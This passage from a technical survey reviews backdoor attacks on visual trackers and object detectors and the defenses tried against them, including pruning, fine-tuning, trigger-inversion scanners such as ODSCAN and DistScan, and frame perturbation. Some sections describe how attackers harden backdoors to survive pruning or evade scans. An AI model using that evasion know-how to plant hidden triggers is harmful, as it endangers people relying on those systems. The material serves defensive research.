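| 0% | 84.01 | 25.52 | – |
| 5% | 51.04 | 26.70 | 27.9 |
| 10% | 50.97 | 27.40 | 17.6 |
| 15% | 50.19 | 27.42 | 17.8 |
| 20% | 50.40 | 29.04 | 9.5 |
| 25% | 46.23 | 25.29 | no gain |
| 30% | 43.31 | 21.69 | no gain |

The best result came at 20%, where the tracker lost 33.61 points on clean videos and gained 3.52 on triggered ones. If losses and gains continued in that ratio, clean precision would reach zero after a gain of about nine points on triggered videos. A full repair would need a gain of about 55 points, since a clean SiamFC++ scores 80.89 on those videos.

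Pruning the first 5% of channels caused nearly all the loss of clean precision. Going from 5% to 20% lowered clean precision by only 0.64 more points and raised attacked precision by 2.34 points, which would be worthwhile if the defender could avoid the initial loss. Fine-tuning afterwards might have recovered some of that loss, but Li and colleagues don't report doing any, so they tested only the pruning half of Liu and colleagues' Fine-Pruning. A defender who followed the original rule of stopping when clean accuracy drops by about 4% would have stopped before removing 5% of the channels.

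It is surprising that removing so few quiet channels did so much harm, because Liu and colleagues' classifiers kept most of their accuracy after losing more than two thirds of their channels. SiamFC++ may depend on its quiet channels, perhaps because it compares two sets of features across every channel. FSBA may also have changed how the tracker uses those channels, or the pruning code, which was written for classifiers, may not have suited the tracker. Pruning a clean SiamFC++ the same way would have helped separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues report no such control.

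Pruning worked much better against the basic version of TAT, the attack that makes a tracker follow the trigger, and this is the clearest case of a classifier defense weakening a tracker backdoor. In 2023, Cheng pruned low-activation channels from the last layer of a backdoored SiamRPN++ and tested the tracker on OTB100. Before pruning, the rate at which the box landed on the trigger was 97.8%, and it dropped sharply as more channels were removed. Cheng concluded that the basic attack could not withstand this defense.

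A likely reason is that the two attacks work differently. TAT needs the trigger in the template to match the trigger in the search region, and a few channels that are otherwise barely active could carry that match. FSBA's changes aren't confined to such channels. This is a guess, because Cheng pruned different trackers from Li and colleagues. Also, Cheng's score measures whether the box lands on the trigger, so a lower score doesn't prove that the box went back to the real target.

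Cheng then changed the attack to survive pruning. For each training batch in the first 60% of epochs, the attacker ranks the last layer's channels by their activation on clean data, masks the less active half, and trains the backdoor through the rest. The new version still hit the trigger 89% of the time with half the channels removed. A further version, also built to evade STRIP, was even more resistant. Reducing the success of these hardened attacks to about 60% required pruning 70% of the channels, which also sharply reduced clean tracking performance.

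This protection only slightly weakened the attack and the tracker's clean performance. Before any pruning, the pruning-aware version hit the trigger 94.5% of the time, 3.3 points less than the basic one, and its clean success AUC was 64.1 instead of 64.6. A defender who downloads a tracker can't tell which version the attacker used, so pruning's success against basic TAT is only limited reassurance.

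Cheng, like Li and colleagues, did not follow pruning with fine-tuning, which completely removed Liu and colleagues' own pruning-aware attack from two of three networks. Cheng's hardened tracker also keeps its backdoor in highly active channels, so fine-tuning might remove it more easily than the basic tracker's backdoor.

OSTrack needed a different kind of pruning because it is a transformer. Huang and colleagues ranked its attention heads by importance to the tracker and masked the least important ones, 12 at a time, up to 132. On LaSOT, performance on triggered videos rose slightly as performance on clean videos fell, but the tracker never came close to normal performance on triggered videos.

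When Luo and colleagues pruned the neurons in the backdoored Faster R-CNN that were least active on clean images, mAP on triggered images fell below its starting value of 10.6. The general damage to the detector apparently outweighed any damage to the backdoor. Pruning also failed on YOLOv5 in *Detector Collapse*, which attributes the failure to an overlap between the neurons that the backdoor uses and those that clean detection needs.

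### Mode connectivity repair

Li and colleagues tried one other way to repair SiamFC++, called mode connectivity repair. Two models trained separately on the same task usually have very different weights, but it is often possible to find a curve between them along which every model performs well. Both end models may contain a backdoor, but the defender trains the curve on clean data alone and takes a model from the middle.

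A simple version uses a quadratic curve,

w(t) = (1 − t)²·w₁ + 2t(1 − t)·θ + t²·w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two models, t runs from 0 to 1, and θ is a third set of weights that the defender trains. At t = 0.5, the repaired model is a quarter w₁, a quarter w₂ and half θ.

Li and colleagues trained another backdoored tracker from a different random start to serve as the second model. They then trained the curve for 100 epochs and took the model at t = 0.5. With 5% clean data, its precision on OTB100 was 82.00 on clean videos and 17.27 on triggered ones. With 10%, it was 84.11 and 22.05. The repair barely affected normal tracking, but precision on triggered videos was lower in both cases than the unrepaired tracker's 25.52.

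The method also requires a second model with the same architecture to make the curve, so a defender who has downloaded a single tracker would have to get another. A defender who could train a clean one would have little reason to keep the suspect tracker.

### Explanations for the failures

One explanation is that the backdoor sits in the backbone, whose features every head uses. Li and colleagues tested part of this by measuring how much the trigger raised the loss of each head. In a clean SiamFC++, the increase was 0.0195 for classification, 0.0512 for box regression and 0.0069 for the head that estimates how central a position is. FSBA raised these figures to 0.7483, 0.5404 and 0.0754. Their earlier, weaker attack, which flips the labels of the classification head, raised the classification figure to 0.4303 but left the other two below the clean tracker's values.

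The trigger therefore affects every head under FSBA. Huang and colleagues found related evidence for BadTrack. They compared 100 frames from ten videos with and without the trigger, and the SiamRPN++ backbone produced clearly different features for the two groups.

A backdoor in shared features could also escape a defense that looks for one faulty part. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this criticism of MIA, which looks for disagreement between the part of a detector that proposes regions and the part that classifies them. MIA assumes that only one part is backdoored. If both use the same corrupted features, they could fail together without disagreeing.

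These results don't show whether a shared backbone makes repair harder. It could plausibly make repair easier, since fixing the backbone would fix every head at once. The missing experiment is to apply the same repair to two versions of one tracker, one backdoored with FSBA and the other with the label-flipping attack. SiamRPN++ would be suitable because the label-flipping attack works fairly well on it, cutting precision to 35.71 with the trigger in the first frame.

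Partial repairs may also gain so little because even a small distance between the backbone's features for triggered and clean frames is enough to cause most of the loss in precision. Li and colleagues trained several SiamFC trackers with different amounts of poisoned data and measured this distance. As it rose from 0.39 to 1.04, precision with a trigger in the first frame fell from 72.43 to 31.31. Precision was 19.21 at a distance of 1.69 and 11.06 at 8.46.

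Most of the harm therefore occurs at small distances. If the same relation held during repair, cutting the distance by 80%, from 8.46 to 1.69, would raise precision by only about eight points. A repair could remove most of the change in the features and still appear to fail. Measuring the distance again after fine-tuning would test this, but Li and colleagues report it only for unrepaired trackers.

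The other main explanation is that clean data does not train the tracker to change its response to the trigger. *Detector Collapse* similarly attributes the weak effect of fine-tuning to a lack of trigger features in the repair data. No tracker experiment has tested this directly. A researcher could do so by fine-tuning one copy of a backdoored tracker on clean frames and another on the same number of frames with triggers and correct boxes.

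Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 5% of the clean data more than doubled the tracker's EAO under the BadTrack attack, so clean frames must give some useful signal. But fine-tuning on all the clean data still did not fully repair the tracker, which suggests that the kind of data matters as well as the amount. The overfitting they describe could also explain this result, in which case better training settings would have helped.

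For mode connectivity repair, Li and colleagues also conjecture that tracking is so much more complex than classification that repairing the predictions on each frame can't repair the whole track. This is hard to assess because their scores cover whole videos. A researcher could test whether the repaired tracker handles single frames well by centering each search region on the target's true position, so that one bad box doesn't spoil the next frame. If the scores were still low, the tracker's single-frame predictions would need more repair.

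### Attackers testing their own attacks

An attack looks more serious if it survives defenses, so researchers who publish attacks have little reason to tune the defenses carefully. Li and colleagues tested their attack on three trackers and three datasets, but tested repairs on only one tracker and one dataset. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned SiamRPN++ on VOT2018 but pruned OSTrack on LaSOT, so neither tracker received both repairs. Luo and colleagues repaired only one of their three backdoored detectors.

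These groups are also less independent than the number of papers suggests. FSBA and the Faster R-CNN attack share three authors, and BadTrack's first and last authors worked at the same graduate school in Shenzhen. Nobody outside the attacking teams appears to have repeated the repairs on FSBA, BadTrack or TAT. The tracker papers also don't report the spread over repeated runs, so it is hard to interpret small differences, such as the 4.8 points between the two mode connectivity results.

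Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both cite adversarial unlearning, which trains a model on inputs altered to make it fail, but neither team reports trying it. Li and colleagues also cite ANP, the newer pruning method, but tested ordinary channel pruning instead. On classifiers, adversarial unlearning and ANP lower attack success more than the methods the two teams tested, even if some of the backdoor survives.

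One of Cheng's tests shows how easily an evaluation can favor the attack. Spectral Signatures looks for poisoned data by scoring how unusual each example's features are. Cheng scored 50 clean and 50 triggered samples with the hardened SiamRPN++ tracker, and the clean ones scored much higher. Cheng counted this as evasion, since the method is designed to give triggered samples the higher scores. But the method is also meant for data in which triggered samples are a small minority, and here they made up half the set. The scores separated the two groups so well that they could still help a defender who knew which group would score higher.

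Cheng tested the same tracker with DF-TND, which checks whether one output reacts far more strongly than the others to an adversarial change in the input. No single output stood out. Cheng replaced the usual class labels with a map of positions in the search region, so the test depends heavily on that adaptation.

Later work also raises doubts about the attack on Faster R-CNN. *BadDet+* (2026) shows cases in which the attack fails to make objects vanish. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the wider finding that earlier poisoning attacks of this kind don't reliably suppress objects, even with extreme amounts of poisoned data. Luo and colleagues' mAP scores show that the trigger badly harms detection, but mAP also falls when boxes are misplaced or duplicated. An mAP below 15 after fine-tuning therefore doesn't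 show how many patched objects are still missing.

The newest papers on tracker attacks add claims that the attacks resist defenses, but little to explain why. Zhang and colleagues report that TSBA, published in March 2026, withstands several potential defenses. *Towards invisible backdoor attacks on multi-object tracking* (2026) reports the same for an attack that hides objects from both tracking-by-detection pipelines and models that detect and track in one step. The tables in Gu and colleagues' 2025 paper on controlling a tracker's bounding box report the box's size and path, but not the results of any attempt to repair the tracker.

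In these tests, standard fine-tuning and pruning with ordinary settings left most of the damage from FSBA and BadTrack in place. The tests provide much less evidence about what a determined defender could achieve, and the success against basic TAT is a reason not to assume that every tracker backdoor resists repair.

### Adversarial repair for detectors

Researchers have begun to build stronger repairs for detectors. *BadDet+* tested plain fine-tuning and FT-SAM, a variant that uses a different optimizer, but left out adversarial fine-tuning because adversarial examples are complicated to generate for detectors. Dunnett and colleagues addressed that problem in May 2026. They knew of only one earlier method for repairing a backdoored detector, which works only on Faster R-CNN and needs both backdoored and clean data.

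Adversarial fine-tuning uses altered images as substitutes for the unknown trigger. For classifiers, the defender solves

min over θ of max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with δ no larger than ε

where x is a clean image, y its correct label, δ a small change to its pixels, f the model, θ the model's weights and L the classification loss. The inner step finds a change that makes the model fail. If the model has a backdoor, that change tends to exploit some of the same weaknesses as the trigger. The outer step trains the model to give the right answer anyway.

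Dunnett and colleagues identify two difficulties with using this on a detector. The defender doesn't know whether the backdoor changes an object's class or makes it vanish, and the two call for different alterations. Their method therefore defines a loss for each goal and gives more weight to the one closer to being met. It changes pixels only inside the bounding box of one chosen object.

The second difficulty is that a detector's normal loss covers many candidate boxes, most of them on the background or on other objects. If a loss gave equal weight to 1,000 candidates and only four matched the chosen object, those four would account for 0.4% of the total. The repair signal would be very weak. Dunnett and colleagues add a loss that covers only the matching candidates,

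softplus(τ − s_true) + softplus(s_other − τ), where softplus(u) = log(1 + eᵘ)

Here s_true is the candidate's score for the correct class, s_other is its highest score for any wrong class, and τ is the minimum score for a detection to count. The first term raises the correct score, which brings back vanished objects. The second lowers the wrong scores so that these objects don't return with an additional false label.

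The method was tested on two convolutional detectors, FCOS and YOLOv5, and on DINO, a transformer, using three datasets. It reduced attack success while preserving more correct detections than repairs designed for classifiers, and clean performance remained competitive. The tests cover triggers that affect the object they are attached to, whatever its class, but not attacks that create false objects in the background.

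As of December 2026, no published work appears to have tried adversarial unlearning, or any other repair designed for tracking, on a backdoored single-object tracker that predicts boxes. Huang and colleagues suggested guarding against BadTrack by mixing or regenerating the backgrounds of training frames to destroy any patches there, while keeping the scenes realistic. They did not test this, and it would not remove TSBA's triggers, which are on the objects themselves.

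Dunnett and colleagues' method would need changes before it could repair a tracker. A tracker selects the highest-scoring candidate without using a fixed threshold, so the repair loss would have to raise the target's score above that of the highest-scoring background candidate. The defender would also need to alter templates, not just search regions, because FSBA can work through the template alone.

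One way to do this would be to adapt FSBA's feature loss. The defender could search for a small patch that moves the backbone's features as far as possible from their clean values, then train the backbone to keep them close to those values. This might make tracking less accurate, because trackers depend on small visual differences to tell similar objects apart. If the backbone ignores every small patch, it might also ignore the number on a racing car, and the tracker could follow the wrong car.

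## Trigger inversion and other scans tried on pools of detectors

A defender who can't reliably remove a backdoor may still be able to detect it with a scan and use a different model. Researchers test a scanner by training a pool of dozens or hundreds of models, planting backdoors in some, and checking how well the scanner's scores separate the backdoored models from the clean ones.

Testing a scanner on a pool of clean and backdoored models shows how often it flags clean ones, which a test on a single backdoored model cannot show. The published pools of models that predict bounding boxes contain detectors, so their results apply most directly to tracking-by-detection, where a defender can scan the detector before using it in a pipeline.

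### The TrojAI rounds

TrojAI was a series of backdoor-detection contests run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Two of its rounds covered object detectors, round 10 in August 2022 and round 13 in February 2023. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Teams received 144 labeled models in round 10 and 185 in round 13 to develop their scanners. They then submitted the scanners to a server that ran them on models the teams had not seen.

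Ten teams met the program's standard in round 10, and their 70 qualifying scanners had an average AUROC of 0.910. All the detectors in that round were trained on COCO images and used one of two architectures, and the triggers either changed an object's class or made it vanish. Only one team met the standard in round 13, which had more datasets, a third architecture and two more attacks, one that created false objects and one that shifted bounding boxes.

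Some round 10 scanners examined only a model's weights, using a classifier trained on the weights of models known to be clean or backdoored. This approach works best when the suspect model closely resembles the training models. *ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen et al., 2024) reports a best weight-based AUROC of 0.694 in round 13. Such scanners also need many training models, and *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) focuses on rounds with at least 40 per architecture.

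Backdoors with class-changing triggers were harder to find in round 10, when the qualifying scanners correctly classified 67% of the detectors that had them and 89% of the rest. The effect of a detector's own accuracy was less consistent. More accurate detectors were easier to classify in round 10 but harder in round 13, when scanners correctly classified 79% of detectors with a clean mAP of at least 0.66 and 90% of the less accurate ones.

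### Django: giving the affected boxes more weight

The team that met the standard in round 13 used trigger inversion. Its members at Purdue University helped develop Django and ODSCAN, two methods that adapt the trigger search to bounding boxes.

Trigger inversion needs a loss that falls as the recovered pattern gets closer to a working trigger. The obvious way to adapt Neural Cleanse to a detector is to average the classification loss over every candidate box near the victim object. *Django* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) showed that this average barely changes even when the attacker's real trigger is present. In one backdoored detector, 84 candidate boxes surrounded the victim object, and the trigger noticeably raised the target class's probability in only about 10 of them.

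Suppose the probability in those 10 boxes rises from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.9 and the other 74 don't change. The attack has succeeded, because one confident box is enough for a false detection, but the average loss falls only from 23.0 to 20.3. Triggers that make objects vanish cause the opposite problem. Another detector confidently labeled about 85% of the boxes near the object as background even without a trigger, so the average loss can be very low before the search has found a trigger. In one search, the loss was below 0.1 while the recovered pattern had a success rate of zero.

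Django gives each box its own weight. The loss for one box is

−IoU(b, b\*) · φ(p^γ; μ, σ) · log p

where b is the candidate box, b\* the object's true box, p the candidate's probability for the target label and γ a constant. φ is a bell curve with center μ and width σ, so boxes whose value of p^γ is near the center count most. The search adjusts μ and σ along with the trigger. The center starts at 0.1 and moves up as the search makes progress, which keeps the focus on boxes that are close to changing their label. Boxes that have already changed count less toward the end.

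Django also shortens the list of victim-target class pairs it searches. A backdoored detector often gives the target class a slightly raised score on clean images of the victim class. Django therefore runs clean images through the detector and keeps a pair if the target class is often among the top five guesses for the victim class. On COCO, this cut the number of pairs from 6,320 to about 93. Across the three datasets, the shortened list still included the attacker's pair for more than 88% of the backdoored detectors.

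Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 of the labeled TrojAI models, with a limit of one hour per model. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Detector and images | Neural Cleanse, adapted | Neural Cleanse with Django's shorter list | Django |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, synthetic traffic signs | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Faster R-CNN, synthetic traffic signs | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| DETR, synthetic traffic signs | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
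| SSD, aerial photographs | 0.53 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Faster R-CNN, aerial photographs | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| SSD, COCO | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

The middle column shows that the shorter list alone did little for Neural Cleanse. The new loss helped more. When Shen and colleagues removed the box weights from Django, AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.75 on SSD and from 0.88 to 0.75 on the other two architectures. That test used only eight models per architecture, so ranking one backdoored model below one clean model lowers AUROC by 0.06.

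An attacker can exploit Django's reliance on confidence. Django's detection score was 1.0 when Shen and colleagues trained backdoors to give the target class a confidence of 0.6 or 0.8, but it fell to 0.6 when they trained them to a confidence of 0.51.

### ODSCAN: narrowing the search

ODSCAN (2024) covers more kinds of attack. It describes each as a change from a victim class to a target class, and treats the background as a class. A vanishing object changes from its own class to background, and a false object changes from background to an object class. A shifted box combines the two, since one box vanishes and another appears elsewhere.

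That definition makes the search very large. A 300 by 300 image has about two billion possible boxes, and the trigger could be in one while the false object appears in another. Cheng and colleagues reduced the search in three ways:

- Triggers in the TrojAI models usually worked only near the object they affected, so ODSCAN places patches on or beside objects and ignores the rest of the image.
- The detector already computes thousands of candidate boxes, 8,732 in the case of SSD, and one of them usually overlaps well with any given area. ODSCAN searches only those.
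- Before the main search, ODSCAN puts random patches on or near objects and records which other classes gain probability. It keeps the five most suspicious victim-target pairs.

The main search then minimizes

Σᵢ Bᵢ · cᵢ · Lᵢ

over the candidate boxes. Lᵢ is the classification loss for the target class and cᵢ the box's current confidence in that class. Bᵢ is +1 for boxes near the victim object and −1 for the others, or the reverse if the victim is the background. The search leaves out cᵢ for the first 20 passes, until a few boxes begin to stand out, and then includes it for 10 more. A box with a confidence of 0.2 then counts 20,000 times as much as one at 0.00001. Like Django's bell curve, this stops the many unaffected boxes from swamping the few affected ones.

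ODSCAN also restricts the trigger's outline to a polygon with adjustable corners, because many TrojAI backdoors respond only to the exact trigger. It flags the detector if a recovered trigger works on at least 60% of the images and gives the target class an average confidence of at least 0.8. It checks confidence because patches can fool clean detectors too. On clean TrojAI models, the recovered patches worked on about 42% of images on average, compared with 85% on backdoored ones.

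Cheng and colleagues compared ODSCAN with four classifier scanners that they had adapted to detectors in the obvious way. These are the results on the labeled models from the two TrojAI rounds:

| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 35% | 20% | 58% |
| Tabor | 32% | 10% | 62% |
| Pixel | 18% | 7% | 56% |
| ABS | 34% | 14% | 61% |
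| ODSCAN | 95% | 6% | 95% |

Cheng and colleagues used the best-performing threshold for each classifier scanner, so poorly chosen thresholds don't explain the gap. They also derived ODSCAN's thresholds from TrojAI's labeled models, which probably makes its 95% somewhat optimistic. The contest server is a better test because its models were new to the scanner. ODSCAN's AUROC there was 0.951 in round 10 and 0.926 in round 13, where the best result from another team was 0.763.

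ODSCAN was also much faster, averaging about 7 minutes per model. Neural Cleanse averaged about 51 hours and took nearly a week on a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO. In a test on 24 models, skipping the step that picks suspicious pairs made ODSCAN 19 times slower but lowered its accuracy by only four points. Restricting the trigger to a square instead of a general polygon lowered accuracy by 21 points.

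The TrojAI attack most relevant to trackers is the one that shifts boxes. ODSCAN caught all 15 detectors with that backdoor. Shifting boxes alone therefore doesn't defeat trigger inversion, at least when the objects have classes.

A recovered trigger can also help repair a backdoored detector. Cheng and colleagues stamped triggers recovered by ODSCAN on clean images, kept the correct boxes and labels, and fine-tuned backdoored SSD and Faster R-CNN detectors on these images. Attack success fell to almost zero for backdoors that changed classes, created false objects or shifted boxes. Ordinary fine-tuning worked only against backdoors that shifted boxes. This supports the explanation that fine-tuning often fails because clean data doesn't teach the model to respond differently to the trigger.

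### Scene-level attacks and DistScan

Django and ODSCAN look for a trigger that turns one class into another. In a scene-level attack, the trigger affects every object in the image, with no single victim class. *Detector Collapse* introduced two such attacks in 2024. SPONGE fills the image with false objects of many classes, and BLINDING makes all the real objects vanish. The trigger can be anywhere in the image, and the attacks corrupt both the class scores and the box positions. The global misclassification attack (GMA), a scene-level attack from 2022, gives every object in the image the same wrong class.

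In August 2026, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* presented DistScan, which examines a detector's raw predictions instead of searching for a trigger. These are the many predictions a detector makes before non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates. In a clean detector, their classes appear in roughly the same proportions as in the training data. A backdoor changes those proportions, even on clean images. GMA, for example, makes the target class more common.

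DistScan works as follows:

1. Run clean images through the detector. For YOLOv5, these are whole images. For Faster R-CNN, they are crops of single objects, ten per class.
2. Collect the raw predictions and discard those with a confidence below 0.0005.
3. Count the predictions for each class and turn the counts into proportions, P.
4. Compare P with the class proportions in the training data, Q, and flag the detector if the difference exceeds a threshold.

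The measure of difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q)/2 and KL(P ‖ M) = Σ P log₂(P/M)

If the training data is 60% cars, 30% people and 10% dogs, and the raw predictions are 58%, 31% and 11%, the divergence is about 0.0004. If the predictions are 40%, 25% and 35%, it is about 0.07.

The main test used 288 detectors, 72 clean and 216 backdoored, trained on COCO or on PASCAL VOC, a smaller dataset with 20 classes. The researchers compared DistScan with ODSCAN and with module inconsistency analysis (MIA), which works only on two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN. Each comparison used 18 clean and 18 backdoored detectors, so a scanner that labels every detector clean is 50% accurate. The table averages the accuracies over the two datasets.

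| Attack | DistScan, YOLOv5 | DistScan, Faster R-CNN | MIA, Faster R-CNN | ODSCAN, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE | 100% | 94.4% | 50% | 50% |
| BLINDING | 98.6% | 97.2% | 83.3% | 50% |
| GMA | 95.8% | 95.8% | 72.2% | 50% |

DistScan's overall average was 96.99%. ODSCAN recovered no meaningful trigger from any detector and called all of them clean.

The researchers set each scanner's threshold to maximize accuracy on the same detectors they were scoring. A real defender can't do this, and it raises the reported accuracies. With 18 clean and 18 backdoored models, even a meaningless score would reach about 59% accuracy on average this way. The effect on DistScan is probably small, since its AUROCs don't depend on a threshold and ranged from 0.91 to 1.00. The researchers also tested a more realistic procedure that sets the threshold from clean models alone.

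DistScan's other settings may be a bigger concern, because the researchers compared several options on this pool and the results for Faster R-CNN depended heavily on the choice. On COCO, raising the confidence cutoff from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered average accuracy from 95.4% to 67.6%. Using randomly chosen whole images instead of crops lowered it to 68.5%. The pool included only strong backdoors, which cut mAP below 0.05 when the trigger was present. Weaker ones may disturb the class proportions less.

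A further test on 360 detectors added two architectures, YOLOv8 and DETR, and three older attacks that each affect only part of the image. DistScan's mean AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for MIA and 0.58 for ODSCAN. DistScan did best in all 18 new settings, but this mean is well below its results on the first pool.

DistScan also depends on an accurate count of each class in the training data. An attacker who provides both the detector and the counts could adjust the counts to match the detector's predictions. An attacker who controls the training could also add a penalty that keeps the proportions of predicted classes normal.

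### Why the other scanners failed

MIA's AUROC against SPONGE was 0.00 on both datasets, which means practically every backdoored detector had a lower inconsistency score than every clean one. MIA missed them all because it flags only high scores. A test that also flagged unusually low scores might have caught most of them. Against the other two attacks, MIA's AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.91, so reversing the test would not help in general.

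ODSCAN's failure is harder to explain. DistScan notes that BLINDING and GMA have no specific victim class and SPONGE has no specific target, which breaks ODSCAN's basic assumption. It adds that ODSCAN searches for a solid-color patch, while an attacker can use a pattern such as a chessboard. Raising the number of search steps from 30 to 100 didn't help.

But Cheng and colleagues had also tested ODSCAN on GMA and reported accuracies of 95% to 100% on three architectures. GMA does have a target class, and a search that starts from any victim class could find it. ODSCAN also recovered working triggers for a hollow circle and a traffic sign, although Cheng and colleagues gave it the correct target class in that test. So the missing victim class doesn't seem to be enough to explain a score of 50% on GMA. It also can't explain ODSCAN's poor results on the second pool, which included the kinds of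 local attack ODSCAN was designed for.

Trigger size may partly explain why ODSCAN failed on the DistScan pool. ODSCAN searches within a square of fixed width, by default about 6% of the image's width. When Cheng and colleagues doubled that width on a set of 24 models, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 66.7%. The DistScan pool used triggers of various sizes, and the researchers ran ODSCAN with its published settings. The images also differed, since Cheng and colleagues ran their GMA test on synthetic street scenes with traffic signs and the DistScan researchers used ordinary photographs. Running ODSCAN on the DistScan pool with several search widths would show how much of the failure comes from its settings.

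The disagreement gives defenders reason to be cautious about a clean result from ODSCAN. ODSCAN did well on unseen TrojAI models, but those came from the same program as the models used to develop it.

### Prospects for scanning trackers

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt at trigger inversion on a single-object tracker. Li and colleagues wrote in 2022 that few classifier defenses could be used against FSBA, because the attack is untargeted and tracking differs so much from classification. They considered defenses that either alter the incoming frames or repair the model, and didn't test any scan for backdoored models. The closest published test is probably the one of DF-TND on TAT, in which no output stood out.

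A class-agnostic tracker has no victim-target pair for Django or ODSCAN to search for, and no class proportions for DistScan to compare. DistScan could use the positions or sizes of the raw boxes instead, but the DistScan paper rejects this for detectors because the training data offers no natural reference for those values. A tracker's defender could get a reference only from clean trackers of the same kind.

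The weighting of boxes is easier to reuse. Siamese trackers also score many candidate boxes, so a search that averaged its loss over all of them would probably have the same problem as the adapted Neural Cleanse. It would make more sense to concentrate on the few candidates that score almost as high as the correct box.

#### Searching for a constant output

A method for models that predict continuous values avoids listing targets altogether. Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, studied models that estimate where a person is looking or which way their head is turned. Every possible direction could be the attacker's target, so the defender can't search them one by one. Their method, DRMGuard, looks for a small change that makes the model give the same output for every image. It minimizes

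λ₁ · V + S + λ₂ · R

V is the variance of the outputs across the altered images, S is the average size of the alteration, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. R measures how much the directions of the model's internal features vary across the altered images, relative to the clean ones. In the backdoored models that Du and colleagues examined, the real trigger cut this variation by more than 90%. They report that DRMGuard did much better than versions of Neural Cleanse and Fine-Pruning adapted to the same models.

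This could suit TAT, which pulls the box onto the trigger. If the defender puts a candidate patch at the same place in every search region, a tracker with that backdoor should put its box there. The defender would have to shift the search regions first so that the real target isn't always in the middle. Otherwise a clean tracker would also give nearly the same output each time, and the search would find low variance without any trigger.

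DRMGuard is poorly suited to FSBA and BadTrack. These attacks make the tracker lose the object without sending the box to any particular place, so its outputs would still vary from one triggered video to the next.

#### Searching in feature space

For those attacks, a defender could search the backbone's features instead of the boxes. The patch search suggested earlier as part of a repair could also serve as a scan. The defender would look for a small patch t that maximizes

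(1/N) · Σᵢ d(φ(zᵢ), φ(zᵢ ⊕ t))

where the zᵢ are N clean templates, ⊕ means stamping the patch on the crop, φ is the backbone and d the distance between features. The search needs no target label. It also doesn't need to run the tracker through a video, so it could find a trigger that appears only in the first frame. BadTrack might be detectable in the same way, since its trigger also changes the features of SiamRPN++ clearly. OSTrack would be more difficult because it processes the template and search region together, and the features of one depend on the other.

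Defenses for pretrained encoders, which turn images into general-purpose features for other models, already work with differences between features. *Mudjacking* (2024) compares the features of an input that the model got wrong with those of a reference input. It calculates how much each pixel contributes to the difference, then groups the pixels that contribute most and treats them as the trigger. This method can't be used as a scan because the defender must already have a triggered image. But an operator whose tracker has failed suspiciously could use it to recover the patch, then fine-tune the tracker on frames that contain the patch and are labeled with the correct boxes, much as Cheng and colleagues did with detectors.

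A feature-space scan, like any search without labels, would need clean trackers for comparison. Suppose the defender flags a suspect tracker only if its features move further than those of every clean tracker in a reference set. If clean trackers are otherwise alike, a set of 19 gives a false-alarm rate of 1 in 20, and a set of 99 gives a rate of 1 in 100. Training that many is unreasonable for someone who wants to check a single download, but a public body could train them once for each popular architecture and share the results.

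Attackers could also adapt. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, a way of training a backdoor so that gradient-based searches have trouble finding its trigger. Against a feature-space scan, an attacker could settle for a weaker backdoor. In Li and colleagues' tests on SiamFC, small feature distances were enough to cause most of the harm, and those results suggest that accepting about 20 points less damage would cut the signal the scan relies on to an eighth.

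## Perturbing frames at run time

A defender who has to use a suspect model can still alter the video frames before the model processes them, which might damage the trigger enough to keep the backdoor inactive. The defender could also use input-perturbation detection, which runs the model on many altered copies of a frame and flags the frame if the output is unusually stable or unstable. Two teams have tried to disable triggers on single-object trackers, but the main tests of input-perturbation detection on models that predict bounding boxes used object detectors, not trackers.

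### Altering frames to disable the trigger

A backdoor often fails when the trigger looks different from the one used in training. In 2022, Li and colleagues tried to use this to disable their own FSBA backdoor in the SiamFC++ tracker. They took OTB100 videos with the trigger in the first frame and randomly changed the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation of every frame by up to 0.4, which for brightness means 60% to 140% of the original.

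Attacked precision was 25.52 without the changes and stayed below 40 at every setting, so even the best setting closed less than a quarter of the gap to clean precision. Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to each pixel, helped less. Attacked precision stayed below 30 at every noise level and was 24.94 at the mildest.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran the same kinds of test on VOT2018, using SiamRPN++ with the BadTrack backdoor. Changing brightness or contrast did not restore tracking. Stronger noise and stronger changes to hue or saturation lowered EAO on both clean and triggered videos.

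These tests probably made the attacks look more robust than they are. Both triggers were black-and-white patches, and changing hue or saturation has no effect on pure black or white. Changing brightness or contrast alters the shades but still leaves a pattern of lighter and darker squares. The color changes therefore affected the target and its surroundings more than the trigger.

Blur can damage a checkerboard much more, because it mixes the squares into gray. *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 kinds of alteration on a YOLOv5 detector whose backdoor makes it miss objects. Changing the contrast had almost no effect on the attack, while moderate defocus blur cut its success rate from 99.9% to 34.5%. The blur also lowered mAP from 52.4% to 42.8%. Neither tracker team reports trying blur.

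ODPure tries to avoid this trade-off by combining many alterations:

1. Apply each of the 15 alterations at three strengths, which gives 45 versions of the image.
2. Restore each version with a diffusion model, an image generator that fills in plausible detail.
3. Run the detector on all 45 and group the boxes that have the same class and nearly the same position.
4. Discard boxes that don't belong to a dense group, which takes about ten similar detections, and keep the most confident box from each group.

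Real objects should reappear in most of the perturbed versions, while the trigger should survive in only some. The table gives attack success rates for YOLOv5 on COCO images.

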